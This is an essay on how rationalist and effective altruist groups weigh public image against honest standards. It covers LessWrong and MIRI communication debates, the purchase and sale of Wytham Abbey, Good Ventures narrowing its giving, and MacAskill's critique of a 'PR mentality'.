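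Similarly, a conference organizer said she had wondered whether to leave some of the controversial guests off the website, in case they gave the wrong impression of the event. But this seemed potentially dishonest to her, as though the organizers were hiding whom they had invited.

Salamon's advice doesn't settle who should have been invited. A community can want to be known for free discussion, or for refusing to give racists a platform, and she would recognize both as standards. Following her advice would at least lead people to argue more about which of these they believe in and less about how the guest list looks. Even some defenders of the conference argued about how it looked. One of them, who had worked on the venue, disputed the word "controversial" by comparing the Twitter followings of *The Guardian* and its American edition, which had published a critical article.

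### Should LessWrong hire PR people?

LessWrong's readers had argued about this in April 2022, in the comments on "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". In that post, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI and should at least try to die with dignity. Some commenters valued the honesty but expected the post to demoralize people and alienate outsiders.

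One commenter couldn't understand why the community didn't take the obvious step of hiring PR people. The commenter argued that if the community was really trying to save the world, every person it put off made the world a little more likely to end. Salamon, the commenter complained, had claimed there was some moral hazard in professional PR but "never explains why, and everyone agrees with her anyway". The complaint is mostly fair to the essay, though Sabien's comment about extortion had given a reason.

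A participant who had worked in communications gave two reasons for caution. First, some statements that are necessary to save the world will make enemies however they are worded, because people who are building something get annoyed when told to stop. Second, the community still had to work out what to do, so it couldn't give up habits that helped it think, even ones with serious drawbacks. A group that already knows its plan can give up some of those habits in exchange for better coordination.

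The advocate of PR answered that the community's best-known enemies weren't AI developers. A discussion of race and IQ had alienated one prominent critic, the advocate said, so good PR might just mean banning that subject. An opponent asked why LessWrong should cater to this critic and not to creationists, who are offended by evolution. The opponent also doubted that a community even partly dedicated to radical honesty "could abide a PR department". The advocate replied that this would be an argument against any PR, and that LessWrong could avoid the worst damage without trying to please everyone.

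The advocate is right that a group can drop one damaging subject without becoming afraid of all of them, but the opponent identified why this is hard to enforce. The advocate also wanted to stop the community's other representatives from saying nasty things, and LessWrong is a public forum where thousands of people speak for themselves. Enforcing this would mean silencing members who mostly came there to talk, which is harder than telling a company spokesman to be quiet.

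Another participant's brother had decided not to worry about advanced AI because Yudkowsky seemed "culty". One of his two main examples was that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. The other was that Yudkowsky had refused to release transcripts of experiments in which he played an AI persuading someone to let it out of confinement. The participant, who had some experience in PR, thought a specialist would have foreseen that the ban would spread the idea.

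That is a good argument for asking a specialist. It gives little support for saying less, because in both cases Yudkowsky had put people off by withholding something.

### MIRI and plain speech

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Salamon once drew a related distinction about MIRI's research, between explaining the research one is already doing and choosing research because it will be easy to explain. She thought explaining existing research deserved a significant share of a researcher's effort, and guessed that MIRI spent about half of its research effort on it. She had mixed views on choosing research for ease of explanation, because in a young field the most promising idea may take years to become clear. As with PR, she worried less about paying attention to an audience than about letting the audience decide what one works on.

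MIRI has since turned much of its attention to the public. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In a 2025 essay on LessWrong, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, urged people to say what they believe about the danger. He argued that listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who treats the fear of extinction as shameful encourages them to dismiss it.

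Soares recommends much the same behavior as Salamon, but this part of his case depends on how listeners react. If embarrassed hedging turned out to persuade more senators, his argument would be much weaker, but Salamon could still argue that the hedging damages the person doing it.

There is little evidence that bluntness persuades people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, won praise from people well outside AI research, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, so its blunt title didn't scare off every respectable reader. But publishers print only endorsements, and nobody tested the book against a milder version. The main difficulty is that endorsements leave out the people who dislike Yudkowsky. Commenters who worried about his image in 2022 conceded that he had many generous admirers, but said the intelligent and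 powerful people who disliked him might matter most.

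## Optics in effective altruism: Wytham Abbey, Good Ventures and the "PR mentality"

Effective altruist institutions have far more money than CFAR or MIRI, and much of AI safety depends on it. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It is also Coefficient Giving's main funder, according to Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety. In *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, says Coefficient Giving funds the fellowship well.

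People in effective altruism often argue about "optics", meaning how a decision will look to outsiders rather than whether it is a good one. Some of them have cited Salamon's essay.

### A manor house near Oxford

In April 2022 the Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity that housed several effective altruist projects, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house built in 1480 near Oxford. It paid just under £15 million and planned to hold workshops there. Open Philanthropy gave £17 million in support, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

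Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of the charity's board who had proposed the project, explained it on the Effective Altruism Forum that December. The best workshops of his doctoral years had been at Oberwolfach, a residential mathematics center in Germany, and he wanted something similar for people asking what most needs doing in the world. Besides the abbey, he and his colleagues had visited two houses, priced at about £6 million and £9 million. Both needed work that would have cost millions and probably taken years, and each had only one large room for both meals and sessions. He estimated that the abbey would be somewhere between moderately cheaper and slightly more expensive than renting venues. Because the charity could sell the building later, he thought the experiment cost much less than it seemed to.

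Cotton-Barratt admitted he had been a little nervous about the optics, but he thought that whether a decision was good should matter more than how it looked.

This resembles Salamon's advice but leaves out half of it. Her Lannisters pay their debts and also make sure everyone knows it. Effective altruists' well-known standard is to spend money where it does the most good, but Cotton-Barratt published no figures that would let anyone check whether the abbey met it. One critic pointed out that he could have written almost the same explanation for a house costing £1.5 million or £150 million.

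The same critic disliked the word "optics" because it implied that an irrational public would misunderstand a sound decision. The critic argued that bad optics come from a reasonable worry that people who control a lot of money will get carried away and find reasons to spend it on themselves. Some of the purchase's defenders made this worry more plausible. Geoffrey Miller suggested that meeting in a building from 1480 might encourage people to think in centuries. Another reader told him this looked like motivated reasoning, and that benefits nobody can quantify are a very convenient excuse for fancy venues. In a related thread, someone proposed asking, as a test, whether the buyers had also considered the advantages of a plainer building, such as deterring grifters and being easier to resell.

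Many members hadn't known about the house. *The New Yorker* had mentioned it in August, but the Forum discussion began with a hostile tweet in December. The timing was bad because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt the month before, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to the movement. Cotton-Barratt said he disliked hype and had planned to announce the venue once it could take applications. One reader replied that a charity shouldn't wait for criticism before explaining a decision of this size, since it was mostly luck that a critic had noticed. Others worried about the staff time this would take, but this reader guessed that only two to ten decisions a year would need explaining.

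The purchase of Wytham Abbey is mainly relevant to whether the audience that matters judges fairly, one of the points on which Salamon and her critics disagreed. Some people in this audience wanted to judge fairly. The member who started the discussion had been "shocked, angry and upset", but later apologized for judging too quickly and no longer had a strong opinion. If the charity had published a page of figures in April, it might have avoided some of this anger.

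### Can anyone calculate optics?

Effective altruists often compare decisions by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. During the argument over the abbey, one member proposed including optics in these calculations. The member conceded that optics are hard to predict, but said the same is true of nearly everything the movement does outside well-tested programs in poor countries. One could estimate how many people would hear of a purchase, how many of them would think worse of effective altruism, and how many of those would otherwise have joined.

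An opponent answered that optics are chaotic. A grand house might impress the important people a movement wants to persuade, or it might convince them that the movement wastes money. Something that looks bad this year may look bold next year and normal in three years. The opponent thought most people were overconfident in predicting optics, and that a group whose actions fit its values could survive most short-term disasters.

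This reply is weak because a conference venue does good only through its effects on people, and those are hard to predict too. One commenter warned against counting the hoped-for benefits while dismissing the harms as mere optics. If nobody can forecast how people will react to anything, the commenter said, the movement should hold its conferences in the cheapest motel. The commenter added that a survey would provide at least some data.

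Another commenter, closer to Salamon's view, thought optics were relevant but that naive attempts to include them often do more harm than good. The commenter argued that people badly want to be liked, so they overrate the safety of being inoffensive. They also fixate on one vivid disaster with a 0.1% chance and forget the harm of seeming to care more about style than substance. The member who had proposed the calculations asked why this was a special problem for optics, since people who enjoy nice venues will overrate those too. The commenter conceded that this was a fair point.

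Two people linked to Salamon's essay. One thought her approach would have protected the movement against Bankman-Fried but not against the purchase of the abbey, and was content with that if the purchase was otherwise sensible. The best support for Salamon came from someone arguing the other side, who asked whether effective altruists should harass productive AI researchers to slow the field down, and answered that they obviously shouldn't, because it would be terrible PR. But people with a standard against harassment wouldn't need to predict the headlines, and would refrain even if they could harass researchers in secret.

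A reader of Cotton-Barratt's explanation asked whether it would be worrying if the staff had decided against the house and paid more to rent conference halls, purely to protect the movement's image. One person replied that they would have thought better of the organization's competence. Another, who worked in communications, said they would probably have given up on working with effective altruists if such reasoning were dominant. This commenter wanted effective altruists to give outsiders an accurate picture of the movement and stop trying to improve its reputation as such.

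These arguments are about how much an organization loses by neglecting whatever a good reputation doesn't cover. The participants had strong views on this but almost no measurements.

### The sale

In 2024 Effective Ventures announced that it would close the venue and sell the house, after hearing from its major donors. Berger, who had been co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, explained that the proposal had arrived while FTX was promising huge sums, which made money seem plentiful, and that after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy demanded more good per dollar and the abbey no longer qualified. Effective Ventures had agreed from the start that Open Philanthropy could ask for a sale.

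Berger also regretted not having objected in 2022. He had not foreseen that a house people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt many people who had nothing to do with it. He wanted a higher bar for spending that might look irresponsible, but he worried that organizations would become too afraid for their reputations to decide anything.

Oliver Habryka thought PR had driven the sale. He wrote that the decision exposed other projects to "any sufficiently large online mob". He asked readers to imagine GiveWell, which recommends charities for their cost-effectiveness, passing over its best candidate because donors found the charity's sanitation work gross. The movement had told the public that it chose whatever would help people most, and he wanted it to have a reputation for doing so. This is very close to Salamon's advice. He later clarified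 that he was mainly objecting to leaving the venue unused while it was for sale.

The best evidence against Habryka is a long comment by the Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the abbey. The employee had considered how much money it saved on events, which events wouldn't have happened without it, and whether the setting improved them. Its running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would now pay for those benefits, but they would have been comfortably acceptable under the standard used before November 2022. PR was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three, and it mattered less than, for example, the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. It counted mostly because some groups might not want to hold events there.

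The employee is describing a decision they had recommended, but the account is specific and includes admissions that support Habryka's case. If the numbers had looked better, the employee would have spent more time on PR and would probably have counted it as a moderately strong reason against the abbey. The employee also expected unusual scrutiny of any recommendation to keep funding it, possibly from Moskovitz and Tuna themselves, and this probably affected how much time they would spend looking for ways to save the project. So PR doesn't seem to have decided the matter, but it may have discouraged a search for alternatives.

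One reader rejected the comparison with GiveWell, arguing that PR would ruin GiveWell's recommendations, which are useful only if they are unbiased, whereas a conference venue exists partly to attract talent and support. The reader suspected that local organizers who had lost their funding were tired of defending a castle. Habryka answered that attention to optics damages people's thinking and incentives just as much in this kind of work. The reader seems right about Wytham Abbey, but the same exception could easily be extended to most of what a movement does, since most of it helps to attract people.

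Cotton-Barratt said that he had never wanted to ignore PR, only to stop it from driving the most important decisions. He used to find it distasteful to model what other people might think of him or his organizations, but he now thought that had been a mistake.

The sale also tests whether an organization can hold a stable standard. Open Philanthropy can reasonably say that it always meant to fund the best uses of its money, and that the abbey stopped being one of them when there was less money to go around. But an outsider saw it pay for a mansion, get mocked, and ask for the mansion to be sold. A funder won't get much of a reputation for keeping its standard if only its staff can check that it did.

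Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to accounts reported by Civil Society. That was about 40% of what the charity had paid, and roughly the 2022 price of the cheapest of the three houses. One person in the original argument had expected the charity to recover at least half its money even in the worst market. A commenter blamed the loss on haste to escape bad publicity, then conceded that haste might not have lost the charity any money. The house had been on the market for 18 months, and Effective Ventures said it had lowered the asking price on professional advice and didn't want to speculate on a recovery.

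### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which together received less than 5% of its annual grants. The foundation said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin", and that its leaders wanted fewer strategies that they believed in more and had time for. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that it wasn't a judgment on the grantees' work.

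The effect on some rationalist projects was severe. Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, had about $200,000 in the bank that November and expected to spend $3 million over the next year. In a fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), he wrote that its past funders could largely no longer support it, for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes him as saying that Open Philanthropy seemed to avoid anything that would do unacceptable damage to Moskovitz's reputation. Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy couldn't use Good Ventures' money for groups that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. He had an obvious stake in this, and he found the rules' exact limits unclear.

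Moskovitz discussed his reasons at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to avoid projects that would hurt their public reputation or were "weird" in ways that burdened them. Moskovitz first called this basically right, and added that such projects also burdened the movement. For example, he thought research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern led people to assume that AI safety was about conscious Terminators.

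Readers took this to mean PR, and Moskovitz withdrew his agreement. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". Each additional cause also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. And he felt responsible for what his grants made possible, and didn't want to wake up to find someone he loathed speaking from a platform he had paid for.

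That wish is closer to honor than to PR, since Moskovitz could hold to it even if no journalist ever found out who had paid. He said he was trying to "get back into integrity" with his own values. A donor can accept Salamon's distinction and still decline to fund her friends.

Moskovitz also refused to explain particular decisions, because he thought any further information would give critics within effective altruism more to attack. He felt that any small concession to them started a fight over a much larger one. Salamon says she also withheld information at CFAR because of how she expected people to react. Moskovitz had learned from his experience in San Francisco too, where many people reviled him and Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he hadn't voted for Boudin. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019, for unrelated work, to a group that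 later supported Boudin. A public correction barely helped. The audience wasn't judging fairly, and no standard of conduct short of vetting every grantee's future politics would have protected him.

Habryka repeated his account in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode from May 2025. He claimed that a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, the staff were predicting how a donor would predict the public's reaction, a good example of what Salamon calls "loopier" thinking. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to take part but sent a written response. One listener thought Habryka had oversimplified Moskovitz's reasons in a way that made him look bad, and quoted several of his comments. Habryka maintained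 that Moskovitz had confirmed the account in broad outline.

Both descriptions are partly right. Moskovitz mentioned reputation, but he also gave reasons that "PR" doesn't cover. The distinction made little difference to grantees, since a small organization with one large funder loses the money either way. The episode is the strongest case in the movement's history for the view that neglecting PR can be expensive, because Lightcone could keep its own standards perfectly and still lose a donor who didn't want the association. The restrictions later loosened somewhat. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy.

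### MacAskill's attack on the "PR mentality"

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published an essay that same month about the movement's future. He wanted the movement to take on helping society through the arrival of AI that can do most human work, including by addressing neglected problems such as AI welfare and AI-assisted coups. He thought caution about public relations was an obstacle to this.

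MacAskill wrote that after FTX collapsed, the core of the movement adopted a "PR mentality". By this he meant judging communication by what is good for effective altruism's brand, instead of asking which ideas are true, important and underappreciated, and how to spread them. He didn't claim to know which decisions were right in the first months after the collapse, but he thought the mentality had lingered.

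He argued first that the PR mentality had failed on its own terms. After a couple of years of talk about improving the brand, he mostly saw online discussion dwindle and more people come to believe that effective altruism was finished. In his experience, PR experts added little and made writing sound like PR, which puts almost everyone off. He also called the mentality "corrosive to EA's soul" ("corrosive" is also Salamon's word). He argued that people who stop concentrating on what is true will end up working on the wrong things, and that because the best projects do vastly more good than merely decent ones, a small error of focus could lose them nine-tenths of their impact.

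The second charge, about damage to people's thinking, is the stronger one. After one of its major donors became a famous criminal, the movement was going to have a bad few years whatever it said, and MacAskill can't show that blunter communication would have made them better. Members can at least look for the damage to thinking in themselves, as Habryka did when he recalled his own loss of nerve.

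MacAskill also argued that effective altruists had less to lose from candor than before. The movement could once hope that careful brand management would make nearly everyone like it. But by 2025 the left disliked its billionaires, the right disliked its association with an AI safety bill in California, and much of the technology industry blamed it for the brief firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Since the movement would be controversial anyway, he wrote, each further controversy would do less harm, and its members could simply argue for what they believed.

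This argument assumes that the damage from neglecting PR levels off, which may not be true. A reply on LessWrong agreed with MacAskill about PR but drew nearly the opposite lesson from the movement's bad name, that anything carrying the label should stay out of areas where being politically toxic is a problem. A politician who dislikes effective altruists can still oppose a bill because effective altruists support it. The writer also thought the PR mentality was much older than FTX, and blamed it for the movement's habit of treating new recruits and donations as achievements rather than costs.

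The same writer also accused MacAskill of it, citing his critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another reader disagreed, saying the review seemed interested only in whether the book's arguments supported its conclusions. The charge is hard to disprove, because someone who finds a blunt book unconvincing may write a similar review to someone who finds it embarrassing.

MacAskill said in a footnote that concern for the truth was compatible with thinking about how a reader might react to different phrasings, in order to show respect and prevent misunderstandings. A commenter distinguished two activities that people tend to lump together as PR. One is suppressing ideas, such as concern for animals that may or may not be conscious. Even if the people keeping quiet remember what they believe, nobody else gets the chance to be persuaded. The other is finding out how an audience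 understands a message. Some people may take "extinction from AI" to mean the loss of jobs, and "AI safety" to mean stopping all AI development. The commenter thought effective altruists did too much of the first and too little of the second, and usually guessed how people would understand a message when they could have tested it. MacAskill agreed that this mattered and that it would be a mistake to dismiss such testing as an obsession with PR.
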